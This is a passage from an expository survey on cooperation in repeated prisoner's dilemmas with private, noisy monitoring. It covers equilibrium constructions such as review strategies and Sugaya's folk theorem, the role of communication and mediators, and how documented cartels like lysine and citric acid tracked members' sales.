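Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund simulated the evolution of such strategies in 1992, starting from a varied population whose members responded only to their partner's last move. Defectors spread first, until a small group of players close to tit-for-tat displaced them. Tit-for-tat then gave way to a more generous strategy. Selection can favour generosity in a mixed population without making it safe from every later mutant, so this result need not contradict Heller.

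A player could try to be safer by retaliating harder than the formula requires. Take b = 0.5 in the running example:

| | Against b = 0.5 | Against constant cooperation | Against constant defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| b = 0.5 | 0.930 | 1.016 | −0.213 |
| Constant cooperation | 0.939 | 1 | −0.357 |
| Constant defection | 0.808 | 1.357 | 0 |

With harsher retaliation, defectors now do clearly worse than the incumbents when they are rare. But players who always cooperate provoke less retaliation, so they do slightly better than the incumbents and would spread until they made up about 36 per cent of the population. A defector would then earn 1.01 and everyone else 0.96, so defectors could still invade, but only after the players who always cooperate had spread.

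### Fixing a partner's payoff

Someone who plays generous tit-for-tat determines the partner's payoff regardless of what the partner does. William Press and Freeman Dyson showed in 2012 that, more generally, a player can enforce a linear relationship between the two players' payoffs, whatever the other does, by using what they called a zero-determinant strategy. An "equalizer" is a zero-determinant strategy that fixes the partner's payoff at a single value.

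*Conditions for the existence of zero-determinant strategies under observation errors* (2021) gives the equations with both private errors and discounting. Let p₀ be the probability that you cooperate in the first round. After cooperating, you cooperate again with probability p₁ if the signal was good and p₂ if it was bad, and after defecting the corresponding probabilities are p₃ and p₄. With the payoffs used here, you fix your partner's payoff at −γ/β if

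δ[(1 − ε)p₁ + εp₂] + (1 − δ)p₀ − 1 = β + γ

δ[εp₁ + (1 − ε)p₂] + (1 − δ)p₀ − 1 = β(1 + g) + γ

δ[(1 − ε)p₃ + εp₄] + (1 − δ)p₀ = −βl + γ

δ[εp₃ + (1 − ε)p₄] + (1 − δ)p₀ = γ.

Each equation covers one pair of actions. The left side compares your discounted chance of cooperating next round with what you did in this one. These differences cancel when added up over the whole game, so the average of the right side must also be zero. That average is β times your partner's payoff plus γ. Generous tit-for-tat satisfies all four equations with β = −0.737 and γ = 0.704, which fixes the partner's payoff at 0.955. A belief-free equilibrium of this kind consists of two players using equalizers on each other.

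Noise narrows the range of payoffs that a player can impose. In the running example, the range shrinks to between 0.27 and 0.73 when ε rises to 0.3. Mamiya and Ichinose (2019), in *Strategies that enforce linear payoff relationships under observation errors*, found the same narrowing without discounting. They also proved that, among strategies that depend only on the previous round, only zero-determinant strategies and those that do not respond to the partner can enforce a linear relationship between the two players' payoffs.

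Errors also weaken extortion. In one example without errors, a player enforces a payoff fifteen times the partner's, and so never earns less than the partner. With observation errors, an extortionist can still ensure that they gain more than the partner from any improvement, but they earn less than the partner when both are close to mutual defection.

### Errors of observation and errors of execution

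These results involve two kinds of error. Mamiya and Ichinose study errors of observation, like those in the running example. In Nowak and Sigmund's simulations, chance affected the actions themselves. In an error of execution, a player means to cooperate but defects, and both players see the defection. Molander's formula, which describes the limit of rare errors, is the same for both kinds. Even when errors are common, the retaliation intensity that makes a partner indifferent is the same if ε is the probability of an execution error rather than an observation error.

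Stability depends heavily on whether players make errors in observation or in execution. The pessimistic result about Blackwell equilibria requires private errors of observation, and so does Heller's conclusion that no known mechanism supports stable cooperation without communication or correlated signals. After an error in execution, the players still agree about what happened, so they can share a plan for dealing with it and don't need to be indifferent. The difficulty that Bhaskar and colleagues found with purification is separate, since it arises without any errors.

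One such plan is contrite tit-for-tat. If you defect by mistake, you keep cooperating through one round of punishment, and your partner then returns to cooperation. But if you misread your partner's cooperation as a defection, you punish them and expect contrition. They know they did nothing wrong, so they treat your punishment as a new offence and punish you, which you in turn regard as an offence. The two of you alternate in punishing each other, as in ordinary tit-for-tat, until another error interrupts the cycle.

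## Tracking beliefs, long reviews and the general folk theorem

In a belief-free equilibrium, you never need to know what your partner has seen. In the approach Sekiguchi published in 1997, you instead track the probability that your partner is still cooperating, and punish once it is low enough. A bad signal can lower that probability only if your partner might really have defected, so each player begins by choosing secretly and at random between grim trigger and constant defection.

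Bhaskar and Obara (2000), in *Belief-Based Equilibria in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma with Private Monitoring*, simplified this construction by making each player's action depend only on that probability. Each player cooperates when the probability is above a threshold and defects when it is below.

### One good signal and one bad one

Let μ be the probability that your partner cooperates this round. If you cooperate too, the probability that they cooperate next round in the running example is

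0.9 × 0.9μ/[0.9μ + 0.1(1 − μ)] after a good signal, and

0.9 × 0.1μ/[0.1μ + 0.9(1 − μ)] after a bad one.

The fraction is Bayes' rule applied to what your partner has just done. It is multiplied by 0.9, the chance that they got a good signal about you, because they will stop cooperating if they didn't.

Suppose your partner chose grim trigger with probability 0.79. A good signal in the first round makes it 97 per cent likely that they cooperated, so μ rises to 0.87. If you then get a bad signal in the second round, the chance that they cooperated in that round is only 44 per cent, and μ falls to 0.39. In ordinary grim trigger, μ starts at 1, so you are certain that your partner cooperated in the first round whichever signal you see, which is why nobody wanted to punish.

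Whether 0.39 is low enough depends on δ. In the running example, cooperating under grim trigger is better than defecting for ever if μ is above

g(1 − 0.81δ)/(0.8δ).

With δ = 0.9, this threshold is only 0.134. Cooperating with someone who has already stopped lowers your payoff by 0.357, probably for only one round, while giving up on someone who is still cooperating may end a long relationship. The more patient you are, the more that relationship is worth, and the surer you have to be that it is over before you stop cooperating. At a belief of 0.39 you would keep cooperating, so your partner could have cheated without being punished.

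Players will choose at random between the two plans only if they are indifferent between them, so the probability of choosing grim trigger at the start must also equal the threshold. With δ = 0.9, players would therefore have to begin by defecting 87 per cent of the time. The equilibrium would still fail, because after two good signals and a bad one μ would be 0.30, and a player would again refuse to punish.

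The construction works only if the threshold is between 0.42 and 0.8875. Repeated good signals cannot raise μ above 0.8875, and a bad signal can lower it from there to 0.42. In the running example, this requires a δ between about 0.36 and 0.57.

### Splitting the game

Players who are too patient for this range can act as if they were less patient by treating one long game as several interleaved ones, a device Bhaskar and Obara take from Glenn Ellison. With nine games, rounds 1, 10, 19 and so on belong to the first, rounds 2, 11, 20 and so on to the second, and what happens in one game doesn't affect the others. Each game is played every ninth round, so the discount factor within it is 0.9⁹, or 0.387. The threshold is then 0.79, the starting probability used above, and the players average 0.68 per round.

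This payoff is well below the 0.955 of generous tit-for-tat. In each of the nine games, a player defects from the start with probability 0.21. Punishment is also slow, since a bad signal in round 1 has no effect until round 10, and only 39 per cent of games last that long. If both players can see a random event, they can instead use it to restart a single game with probability 0.6 after each round, which raises the payoff to 0.79.

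Players do much better when signals are more accurate. When ε = 0.01, twelve interleaved games give a payoff of 0.91, and payoffs can get arbitrarily close to 1 if errors are rare enough and the players patient enough. Sekiguchi proved this for some prisoner's dilemmas, and Bhaskar and Obara proved it for all of them. Bhaskar and Obara also obtained the unequal payoffs of the folk theorem with a shared random event, provided that g is at least as large as l or the signals are sufficiently correlated. Obara's *The Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Private Monitoring* (1999) showed that a similar mixture can work in large groups when monitoring is almost perfect.

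The random start becomes unnecessary if errors are slightly correlated. In the running example, both signals are wrong at the same time in 1 per cent of cases. If this rose above 1.11 per cent while each player's error rate stayed at 10 per cent, Bhaskar and Obara's conditions would allow both players to start with grim trigger for certain. Just above that level, however, only a very narrow range of discount factors is suitable.

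### Judging several rounds together

Players can also make punishment more accurate by waiting for more signals. Roy Radner introduced review strategies in 1985, and Matsushima adapted them to private monitoring in his 2004 folk theorem. Players divide the game into phases, and each player repeats one action throughout a phase. At the end of the phase, each player counts the bad signals and decides whether to be generous or harsh in the next one.

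In the running example, five rounds are enough. Suppose your partner cooperates for five rounds and fails you if they see two or more bad signals. After failing you, they defect throughout the next phase with probability 0.28. A partner who is already defecting starts cooperating again with the same probability if you pass. You fail 8.1 per cent of the time if you always cooperate and almost always if you always defect, so the likelihood ratio L is 12.3 instead of 9. The formula 1 − g/(L − 1) then gives a payoff of 0.968, compared with 0.955 for generous tit-for-tat.

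At the start of a phase, cooperating throughout and defecting throughout are equally good for you, whatever your partner's state, so you don't need to know that state. Defecting in only some rounds is worse than either plan. A single defection in the first round gains you 0.357, but it raises your chance of failing from 8 to 31 per cent, which lowers your expected future payoffs by 0.372.

This works only if you don't know your partner's count. If you knew that they had already seen two bad signals, you could defect for the rest of the phase without making things worse. With conditionally independent signals, you can't learn anything about their count from what you see.

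Longer phases make cooperation possible with much worse signals. When ε = 0.4, the only belief-free equilibrium of the running example is permanent defection, however patient the players are. But over 1,000 rounds, someone who always cooperates produces about 400 bad signals and someone who always defects about 600. If players fail anyone with more than 425, a partner who always cooperates fails about 5 per cent of the time, and the payoff is 0.98. With more noise, players need a longer phase, but they can still get a payoff close to 1.

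Long reviews require patient players. One defection changes the result of the 1,000-round review with a probability of only about 0.0013, for the same reason as in the square-root limit described earlier. The penalty for failing must therefore be equivalent to losing about 270 rounds of cooperation. Such a distant risk deters players from taking an immediate gain only if the game lasts about 1,400 rounds on average, compared with ten in the experiment.

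### Correlated signals and secret price cuts

Correlated errors can break even a short review. In the five-round version with ε = 0.1, suppose that errors have a correlation of 0.7, perhaps because the same disturbance affects both players' signals. You know that your partner is cooperating in the first phase, so if you see three bad signals in a row, all three must be wrong. Your partner's signals about you were probably wrong too. This gives an 82 per cent chance that you have already failed the review, so you do better by defecting in the last two rounds.

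Matsushima (2002), in *Repeated Games with Correlated Private Monitoring and Secret Price Cuts*, found a way around this for signals correlated through a common shock. In a market like Stigler's, all firms sell more in a boom and less in a recession, so a firm with poor sales can guess that its rival's are poor too. If each firm counted months of low sales, it could also guess how its review was going.

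A firm can instead count months whose sales fall within a combination of levels that is equally likely in a boom and a recession when its rival keeps to the agreed price, but more likely when the rival cheats. The rival then cannot infer anything about the count from its own sales. Such a combination exists in general only if firms can distinguish many sales levels relative to the number of possible shocks and prices.

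Matsushima concluded that two sufficiently patient firms can sustain the full cartel price without talking to each other, even though both can secretly undercut it. This contradicts Stigler's conjecture that secret price cuts would undermine the agreement. Matsushima's firms, unlike Green and Porter's, don't start price wars when demand falls, because the fall doesn't affect their future prices.

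In *Characterizing Belief-Free Review-Strategy Equilibrium Payoffs under Conditional Independence*, Yamamoto (2012) showed that the payoffs possible with independent signals remain possible with any kind of slight correlation between signals. Yamamoto also proved a folk theorem for prisoner's dilemmas with any number of players and any amount of noise. In larger groups, players have to agree on whom to reward or punish, so they use some phases to exchange messages through their actions.

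### Blocks for games other than the prisoner's dilemma

The previous sections described a game in which belief-free equilibria give each player only 1/5, although the players could average 1/2 each. The column player had to be willing to accept −1 in some rounds, and no reward was large enough to make this as good as taking 2. Johannes Hörner and Wojciech Olszewski overcame such limits in 2006 by grouping rounds into blocks. Players need to be indifferent between a generous plan and a harsh one only at the start of each block. During the block, they follow an agreed pattern, and anyone who departs from it faces punishment before the block ends. The column player now strictly prefers to accept −1, and sufficiently patient players can each get as close to 1/2 as they like.

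Hörner and Olszewski proved a folk theorem for general games in this way, but only for almost perfect monitoring. At the start of each block, the players use their actions to tell each other which plans they have chosen, and they can be nearly certain that the message has arrived.

Replacing each round of a block with a long review seems a natural way to handle noisier signals, but it creates a problem because your partner's actions in the second review depend on what they saw in the first. As you watch those actions, you learn something about their earlier signals, which may change what you want to do. They can then learn from your reaction, and you from theirs. Sugaya (2011), in *Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, calls this a chain of learning.

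### Sugaya's folk theorem

For years, nobody knew whether the folk theorem held under general private monitoring. Kandori called this "one of the best known long-standing open questions in economic theory". Sugaya concluded that it holds for almost every signal structure if players are patient enough and can receive enough different signals. The result doesn't require players to communicate or observe a shared random event. The 2011 version of the paper covers any number of players, while Sugaya (2022), under the same title, states the result for two.

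His equilibrium consists of very long phases. At the start of each phase, the players tell each other whether they are in a generous or a harsh state by repeating one of two actions for a while. With the running example's signals, 100 rounds of cooperation would produce about 90 good signals and 100 rounds of defection about 10, so the receiver would almost never misunderstand.

Several reviews follow, each lasting T rounds. In the prisoner's dilemma, your partner keeps a score of good signals about you, and every good signal reduces your future punishment by the same amount, which is 0.357/0.8 = 0.446 in the running example. If luck makes your score far too high, your partner has no punishment left to remove. They stop scoring you from the next review on, and your best action is then to defect.

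You can't see the score, so your partner sends you a message about whether they have stopped, again by repeating an action. You usually ignore it because you already know from your own signals that an extreme score is very unlikely. The chance of error from your signals shrinks like e^(−T), while the message takes only about √T rounds, so its chance of error shrinks like e^(−√T). Leaving out constants, with T = 100 these chances are one in 10⁴³ for your signals and one in 22,000 for the message. If your partner later does something unexpected, you therefore conclude that they misread a message from you and don't revise your view of the score, which ends the chain of learning.

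Occasionally, you do act on the message. You then adjust your partner's future payoff so that they are indifferent among all their actions for the rest of the phase and have no reason to lie. If you misread the message, they can usually tell from their own unusual signals that something has gone wrong, and they make you indifferent in the same way. This step relies on correlation between the players' signals, which is also what made simple reviews fail.

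These strategies are almost best replies. To make them exact, one player reports at the end of the phase, again through actions, how often each combination of action and signal occurred. The partner uses the report to correct any small errors in that player's incentives. A random draw determines which player reports, so during the reviews each knows that the correction may apply to them. Only one player reports, because a player who had already learned something about the other's history might gain by misreporting. To discourage lying, the partner adds a small penalty based on the squared difference between what they saw and what the report implies they should have seen. A truthful report minimizes the expected penalty.

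Sugaya's theorem doesn't cover the running example, because the proof in the 2011 version requires each player in a two-player prisoner's dilemma to have at least six possible signals, and the subjects in the experiment had two. Matsushima's 2004 theorem does apply, because the subjects' signals were independent. Sugaya's proof also sets the review length T to 1/√(1 − δ), which is about three rounds when δ = 0.9. For reviews to last 1,000 rounds, players would have to expect a game of a million rounds.

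### Weakly belief-free equilibria

Kandori (2008), in *Weakly Belief-Free Equilibria in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, looked for a simpler approach. In a belief-free equilibrium, your plan would still be optimal if you learned your partner's whole history. Kandori requires this only for the history up to and including your partner's last action, so you may still need to estimate the signal they have just received.

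If strategies depend only on the last round's action and signal, the analysis is fairly easy. For each pair of actions today, one can calculate each player's total payoff from now on, including the effect of today's actions on later play. Kandori treats these totals as the payoffs of a one-round "reduced game". The players' last signals then act as private recommendations about how to play it, and the strategies form an equilibrium if no player ever wants to ignore a recommendation.

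Every belief-free equilibrium satisfies this weaker condition, but some other equilibria that satisfy it give higher payoffs. In Kandori's example of a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the players use pure strategies, get more than they could in any belief-free equilibrium, and always strictly prefer the action they are supposed to take. This equilibrium therefore avoids the objection that indifferent players have no reason to randomise correctly.

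Strict preferences aren't possible in the running example, though, because they require correlated signals and the example's signals are independent. The reasoning behind Matsushima's 1991 theorem therefore applies to the last signal, and players can respond to it only if they are indifferent.

### Comparing the constructions

| Construction | Signal accuracy | Patience | Correlation | What a player keeps track of | Payoff in the running example |
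|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief-free | ε up to about 0.35 in the example | Moderate | Irrelevant | Last signal, or one of two states | 0.955 |
| Random start with grim trigger | Almost perfect, for payoffs near 1 | A middle range, or more if players split the game | Not needed, but can help | A probability for each interleaved game | 0.68 |
| Review strategies | Almost any | Rises steeply with noise | None, very little, or only a common shock | A count of bad signals in each phase | 0.968 |
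| Hörner and Olszewski's blocks | Almost perfect | Very high | Matters little, since errors are rare | A script for each block | Not covered |
| Sugaya's phases | Almost any | Extreme | Almost any | Scores, messages and reports | Not covered |
| Weakly belief-free | Depends on the game | Depends on the game | Needed for strict incentives | Last action and signal, in the simplest version | At least 0.955 |

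The payoff for review strategies applies to five-round phases, and the payoff for the random start applies to nine interleaved games without a shared random event.

With signals as accurate as those in the experiment, two simple constructions give more than 95 per cent of the payoff from full cooperation. The later, more general theorems mostly add results for noisier signals, correlated signals and other games, where players need far more patience than a ten-round game allows.

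These proofs show that an equilibrium exists if players are patient enough, but not that players would discover or use such strategies. Constant defection is still an equilibrium, and it requires no counting or coordination. Review strategies and Sugaya's phases still rely on indifference at the start of each phase, so the earlier doubts about stability apply to them too. For example, a player who always defects against a five-round reviewer averages 0.968, exactly what another reviewer would get.

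## Sharing reports and checking partners: theory and the record of cartels

Sugaya's players can communicate only through their actions, so they send messages by repeating an action for many rounds. Real partners can usually talk directly. If both players announce their signals after each round, and future play depends only on the announcements, then the announcements serve as a public signal and both players always know whether they are cooperating or punishing.

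This works only if the announcements are true. In the lottery scheme from the public version of the running example, a round with a bad signal brings a 6.1 per cent risk of permanent defection. If only you see the signal about your partner and it is bad, you know it is wrong because your partner cooperated. Reporting it would put your own future at risk with no benefit to you, so you report a good signal. Your partner does the same, so nobody reports a bad signal and both of you can cheat unpunished.

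Compte (1998), in *Communication in Repeated Games with Imperfect Private Monitoring*, uses the term "revelation constraint" for the need to make honest reporting worthwhile. This constraint makes sanctions hard to enforce because players don't want to trigger a sanction that also hurts them.

### Reports that don't affect the reporter

One solution is to make your future payoff independent of what you report, which leaves you indifferent between lying and telling the truth. Suppose a bad report about your partner lowers their future payoff by x and leaves yours unchanged. Cheating raises the chance of a bad report from 0.1 to 0.9, so x has to be at least 0.357/0.8 = 0.446 to deter it. A player who cooperates still gets a bad report a tenth of the time and so loses about 0.045 per round on average. That leaves a payoff of 0.955, the same as in generous tit-for-tat.

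The players could avoid this loss if one of them received the fine. With two players, the fine could only go to the person who made the report, who would then report a bad signal every time. With three players, it can go to someone else. Suppose Ben reports on Ann, Cleo reports on Ben, and Ann reports on Cleo. Ann's fines go to Cleo, Ben's to Ann, and Cleo's to Ben. Nobody receives a fine that they imposed, and each player pays and receives 0.045 per round on average, so all three get the full payoff of 1.

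Kandori and Matsushima (1998), in *Private Observation, Communication and Collusion*, proved folk theorems for players who voluntarily report what they have seen. Ben-Porath and Kahneman (2002), in *Communication in Repeated Games with Costly Monitoring*, summarise the two conditions that the signals must meet. If either of two players deviates, the others must be able to detect it statistically by pooling their information, and to tell which of the two deviated. Both conditions rely on reports from players who are not under suspicion, so there must be at least three.

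Compte also needed at least three players for his folk theorem, because a group of that size may be able to detect a deviation without a report from everyone. His theorem covers payoffs that are higher for every player than those in a one-round equilibrium, which is not a restriction in the prisoner's dilemma.

The same reasoning applies outside price-fixing. Firms that agree to share details of security breaches have an incentive to hide their own, because disclosure can damage their reputation and share price. *On the Role of Public and Private Assessments in Security Information Sharing Agreements* (Naghizadeh and Liu, 2016) models such an agreement as a many-player prisoner's dilemma. Each firm forms an imperfect private opinion about whether the others are disclosing honestly. If the firms can report these opinions to each other, Kandori and Matsushima's theorem applies, and sufficiently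 patient firms can sustain disclosure.

### Reporting less often

Compte did not obtain a similar folk theorem for two players, but he showed that they can almost always get close to an efficient outcome. His players delay their reports.

Suppose the two players in the running example report every second round, and you pay a fine only if both of your partner's signals about you were bad. This happens with probability 0.01 if you are honest and 0.09 if you cheat once. The fine must therefore be at least 0.357/0.08 = 4.46, ten times as large as before, but an honest player pays it so rarely that the expected fine per report is still 0.045. That amount is now spread over two rounds instead of one, so the payoff rises to about 0.978, ignoring discounting between them. With reports every third round, the payoff would be about 0.985, but the fine would be worth 45 rounds of cooperation, far more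 than players can lose in a game that lasts ten rounds on average.

Like the reviews in the previous section, this works only if you can't tell what your partner has seen so far. Private signals cause the original difficulty, but they help here by hiding that information.

### Cross-checking reports that nobody can verify

None of these results shows that talk is necessary. Kandori and Matsushima acknowledged this, and Sugaya later proved that extremely patient players can usually cooperate without it. Awaya and Krishna (2019), in *Communication and cooperation in repeated games*, therefore fixed the players' patience and asked when talk lets them do better. They found that talk helps if each signal alone is a poor guide to the partner's action, but the two signals are strongly correlated when both players cooperate and less correlated when one cheats. In a 2016 paper, they had found this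 pattern in a two-firm version of Stigler's market, where it results from random variation in customers' search costs.

In a version of the running example with ε = 0.499, each signal is almost a coin toss. The two players' signals agree 95 per cent of the time when both cooperate, but are independent when either defects.

Without talk, the players can hardly cooperate. Suppose you plan to defect in every round, whatever you see. In any one round, this changes the chance that your partner gets a bad signal by at most 0.002. By round t, their chance of cooperating has fallen by at most 0.002(t − 1). With δ = 0.9, this averages at most 0.018 over the game, which lowers your payoff by at most 1.357 × 0.018 = 0.024 per round. You gain 0.357 in every round in which you would otherwise have cooperated. In an equilibrium this plan can't be profitable, so you can't have been cooperating in more than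 0.024/0.357, or about 7 per cent, of rounds. Awaya and Krishna use the same kind of deviation, to a single fixed action, to derive an upper limit on what players can achieve without talk in any game.

Suppose the players now announce their signals simultaneously and, after each mismatch, switch to permanent defection with a probability of about 9 per cent. The announcements of two honest cooperators differ 5 per cent of the time. If you cheat, your own signal no longer helps you predict your partner's, so your announcements will differ about half the time whatever you say. A mismatch is thus about ten times as likely when you cheat, and the formula 1 − g/(L − 1) gives a payoff of 0.96. A cooperator gains nothing by lying, because their true signal is the best guess of what their partner will announce.

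Nobody can verify either announcement in this scheme, but the players can check whether the two agree. The check fails if both players announce "good" every time, because their announcements then always agree and don't deter cheating. The scheme also works only if cheating makes the signals less correlated. Awaya and Krishna give an example in which cheating makes them more correlated and talk doesn't help.

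### Paying to look

In the models so far, players receive their signals for free. In *The Folk Theorem for Repeated Games with Observation Costs* (Miyagawa, Miyahara and Sekiguchi, 2004), players can pay to find out exactly what others did in a round, and the others can't tell whether they have looked. For example, a firm that normally sees only its own sales might pay to discover its rivals' prices.

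Paying to check what your partner did is worthwhile only if you might want to act differently depending on what you see. Under grim trigger, you are certain from the first round that your partner is cooperating, so you won't pay to check, and your partner can cheat in that round without being seen. Randomising by your partner would give you something to find out, but that alone isn't enough to make you check. In a belief-free equilibrium like those of Ely and Välimäki, defecting is always one of your best actions, whatever your partner has done. Knowing what they did couldn't improve your payoff, so you still wouldn't look.

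Ben-Porath and Kahneman solved this problem for players who can talk. They divide the game into segments of K rounds. The monitor picks a round at random in which to look, and the player being monitored secretly picks a round in which to depart from the agreed action (two rounds in the full construction). At the end of the segment, the player announces when he departed, and the monitor simultaneously announces when she looked and what she saw. If the announcements contradict each other, both are punished, because nobody can tell who is at fault. A monitor who guesses instead of looking, or a player who adds an extra departure, faces at least a 1/K chance of a contradiction.

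Suppose K is 100 and looking once lowers a player's payoff by 5, the value of five rounds of cooperation. The average loss from looking is then 0.05 per round. In the running example, one secret defection by each player per segment lowers each player's average payoff by another 0.01. Because observation is exact, honest players' announcements never contradict each other and no one is punished, so each player gets about 0.94 per round. But a monitor will give up 5 to avoid a 1 per cent risk of punishment only if the punishment would take away the value of at least 500 rounds of cooperation. The relationship must therefore be very long when looking lowers payoffs this much. If players are patient enough, they can make K so large that the loss per round becomes negligible, and the folk theorem holds however much looking lowers their payoffs.

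Looking once per segment avoids a problem that would arise if monitors decided at random in every round whether to look. They would have to be indifferent between looking and not looking each time, so the other player would have to compensate them for every look. If a monitor happened to look many times, the compensation owed would exceed what the rest of the game could provide.

Being able to check a partner's actions can be valuable even if players rarely do it. Ben-Porath and Kahneman describe a partnership, based on work by Radner, Myerson and Maskin, whose output is high with probability 5/6 if both partners work, 1/2 if one does and 1/6 if neither does. If both work, each gets a payoff of 1. If they see only the output, their payoffs can't total more than 1 in equilibrium, however patient they are, because low output doesn't reveal who shirked. If each can pay to see what the other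 did, the total can get close to 2.

Miyagawa and colleagues showed that players can achieve this without announcements by using their actions as messages. Observing a partner's actions has a cost, so players need an incentive to look. Here too, the folk theorem holds however large that cost is. The free signals can be very uninformative, as long as each player's action has some effect on what at least one other player sees.

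### A mediator who asks for defections

A secret departure tests whether the monitor is paying attention. *The Dilemma of the Cypress and the Oak Tree* (Rahman, 2014) opens with a similar test from the Spanish novel *Lazarillo de Tormes*. A blind man and a boy agree to share some grapes by eating them one at a time. The blind man starts eating two at a time, and when the boy keeps quiet, the blind man works out that the boy has been eating three at a time.

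A mediator can test whether a monitor is watching by privately asking a player to defect now and then and checking whether the monitor reports it. A monitor who hasn't looked doesn't know when to report a defection. In Rahman's model, requested defections also help when a shared signal doesn't reveal who cheated.

The shared signal used earlier to illustrate grim trigger under almost-public monitoring is good with probability 0.9 if both players cooperate, 0.5 if only one does and 0.3 if neither does. Suppose this signal is fully public and the payoffs are those of the running example. A bad signal is five times as likely when one player cheats as when both cooperate. If any punishment must fall on both players, each therefore gets at most 1 − 0.357/4 = 0.911, however patient they are.

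Now a mediator privately asks each player to defect with probability 0.1 and to cooperate otherwise. After the signal arrives, the mediator makes the requests public. If exactly one player was asked to defect, that player gives w of future payoff to the other after a good signal and receives w from the other after a bad signal. Otherwise, no payoff is transferred.

If the mediator asks you to cooperate, there is a 10 per cent chance that your partner has been asked to defect. In that case, your cooperation raises the chance of a good signal from 0.3 to 0.5, which is worth 0.2 × 2w = 0.4w to you. Since you don't know whether this is such a round, cooperating is worth 0.1 × 0.4w = 0.04w overall. If w is about 9 or more, this exceeds the 0.357 you would gain by defecting. If you are asked to defect, you want to obey, because by cooperating you would give up 0.357 and make it more likely that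 w goes to your partner.

The transfers waste nothing, so the only loss comes from the requested defections, and the players average 0.9. If the mediator asks for defection only 1 per cent of the time, they average 0.99, but w has to be about 89. Greater patience therefore raises the payoff, which it could not do when both players had to be punished together.

### How cartels monitored their members

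Cartels are illegal in most countries, so their members can't ask a court to enforce the agreement. Harrington and Skrzypacz (2011), in *Private Monitoring and Communication in Cartels*, studied how several cartels monitored compliance, relying mainly on European Commission decisions. In the markets for citric acid and lysine (an animal feed additive), sellers usually negotiated a price with each industrial buyer, so firms couldn't observe their rivals' prices or sales, as in Stigler's model.

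The five major lysine producers ran a cartel from the early 1990s until mid-1995. Each had a sales quota and reported its sales by telephone or mail to Kanji Mimoto of Ajinomoto, a member firm. He prepared monthly "scorecards" for the cartel's quarterly meetings. A firm that had sold more than its quota had to buy lysine from firms that had sold less.

The citric acid cartel operated over roughly the same period. Its members sent monthly figures to an executive at Hoffmann-La Roche, who reported the results by telephone. Swiss auditors checked the figures. A firm that exceeded its quota in one year had to buy from the others in the next. In November 1991 the cartel decided that Haarmann and Reimer should buy 7,000 tons from Archer Daniels Midland, and it seems to have done so. Members of the vitamins cartel also compared their market shares with their quotas at quarterly meetings and compensated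 each other for differences. Such compensation dates back at least to the International Steel Agreement of 1926, under which a country paid $4 for each ton above its quota and received $2 for each ton below it.

Some cartel members misreported their sales when accurate reports would have cost them money. Cheil, a member of the lysine cartel, told the European Commission that it had given the others misleading figures. Ajinomoto, whose employee kept the scorecards, hid 3,500 tons from the auditors, equal to nearly 5 per cent of its worldwide quota for 1992. One internal memo read, "Hide 1,000 tons in Thailand internal business." Even so, the lysine agreement was largely successful, and production in the citric acid cartel stayed very close to plan. In the carbonless paper cartel, a later comparison with actual sales showed that the reported figures had been accurate.

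Harrington and Skrzypacz built a model to explain why honest reporting could be worthwhile. For every unit it reports selling, each of n firms pays a total of z, split equally among the others. If a firm takes a sale from a rival, it pays z and also loses its share of the z that the rival would have paid. This has the same effect as raising its cost per unit by nz/(n − 1), so each firm charges a higher price.

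A firm can save z by hiding a sale. The cartel deters this by making collapse more likely when total reported sales are low. Firms don't exaggerate their sales either, because the total might then exceed the largest possible demand, which also risks collapse. If demand were fixed and known, any lie would show up in the total, and honest firms would never suffer a collapse. When demand varies, the cartel sometimes collapses after honest reports of weak sales, much as Green and Porter's firms start price wars when no one has cheated.

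These collapses can be expensive. In the simplest version of the model, with very patient firms, they destroy a fraction

(n − 1) × (maximum demand − average demand)/average demand

of the extra profit from collusion. If average demand is 10 per cent below the maximum, two firms lose 11 per cent of that profit and five firms lose 44 per cent. The scheme fails once the fraction reaches 1. If all levels of demand between a minimum and a maximum are equally likely, a cartel of five, like the one in lysine, needs the maximum to be less than 5/3 of the minimum. Harrington and Skrzypacz think that many cartels meet this condition, because only unexpected changes in demand matter and commodities have few of them.

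Sales reports may be useful even if the true figures come out later. According to *Facilitating collusion by exchanging non-verifiable sales reports*, firms that report promptly can correct an unexpected shift in market shares without waiting for those figures, and so rely less on price wars. Spector (2020), in *Cheap talk, monitoring and collusion*, also argues that sales reports can help a cartel when nobody can verify them.

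### What the records leave uncertain

The quotas, reports and transfers in Harrington and Skrzypacz's model are well documented in cartel records, but the rule that makes honest reporting worthwhile is not. Harrington and Skrzypacz found little evidence that members discussed what would cause a cartel to collapse, and even the 1926 steel agreement did not specify what would happen if a country refused to pay. They also lacked the prices at which members bought from each other, which determine how large the penalties were.

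Firms often reported less frequently than they made sales and settled their accounts less frequently still. This fits Compte's argument for delay, but Harrington and Skrzypacz suggest that firms may also have wanted to offset transfers against each other, because large payments might attract the authorities' attention.

Many cartels had outside help. Rahman cites a review by Robert Marshall and Leslie Marx of 22 European Commission decisions on industrial cartels from 2000 to 2005. At least half involved trade associations or other third parties. Aoyagi and colleagues cite a survey by Margaret Levenstein and Valerie Suslow, which identified industry associations and joint sales agencies as helping cartels by collecting and distributing information. Such associations could be more common in industries where collusion is easy anyway, so finding them in successful cartels doesn't prove that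 they caused the success. Independent auditors were less common, and Harrington and Skrzypacz knew of no documented case in a domestic American cartel. An auditor can check the invoice for a reported sale, but a firm can hide a sale by withholding the invoice.

Associations can often publish industry totals legally. The reasoning, as Awaya and Krishna (2020) describe it in *Information exchange in cartels*, is that firms will struggle to collude if they can't identify who cut prices. In Harrington and Skrzypacz's model, the total is enough to decide whether the cartel continues, but the transfers require each firm's figure.

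Unpunished cheating is also hard to interpret. Lawyers for accused firms often argue that a cartel was ineffective because its members took each other's customers without retaliation. Rahman replies that a working cartel might tolerate such episodes or even need them, as the mediator in his model does. A lenient strategy would also leave many suspicious events unpunished. To decide between these explanations, an investigator would need to know what each firm believed when it did not retaliate.

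Most of the detailed evidence comes from cartels that were caught. Firms that send each other monthly sales figures leave documents for investigators to find, while firms that collude by watching only their own sales leave very little. Communication could therefore be common among prosecuted cartels even if many other firms collude silently. This means we can't tell from the prosecuted cases whether firms need to communicate in order to collude.

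The documents also lack the quantities that the theory depends on. Aoyagi and colleagues point out that public data are unlikely to include firms' private information, their discount factors or the probabilities that link signals to actions. The lysine scorecards record what each firm claimed to have sold, but not how reliably it could detect a price cut or how long it expected the cartel to last. Calculating how much cooperation the firms could have sustained without the scorecards would require estimates of ε and δ.

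## Laboratory experiments with people

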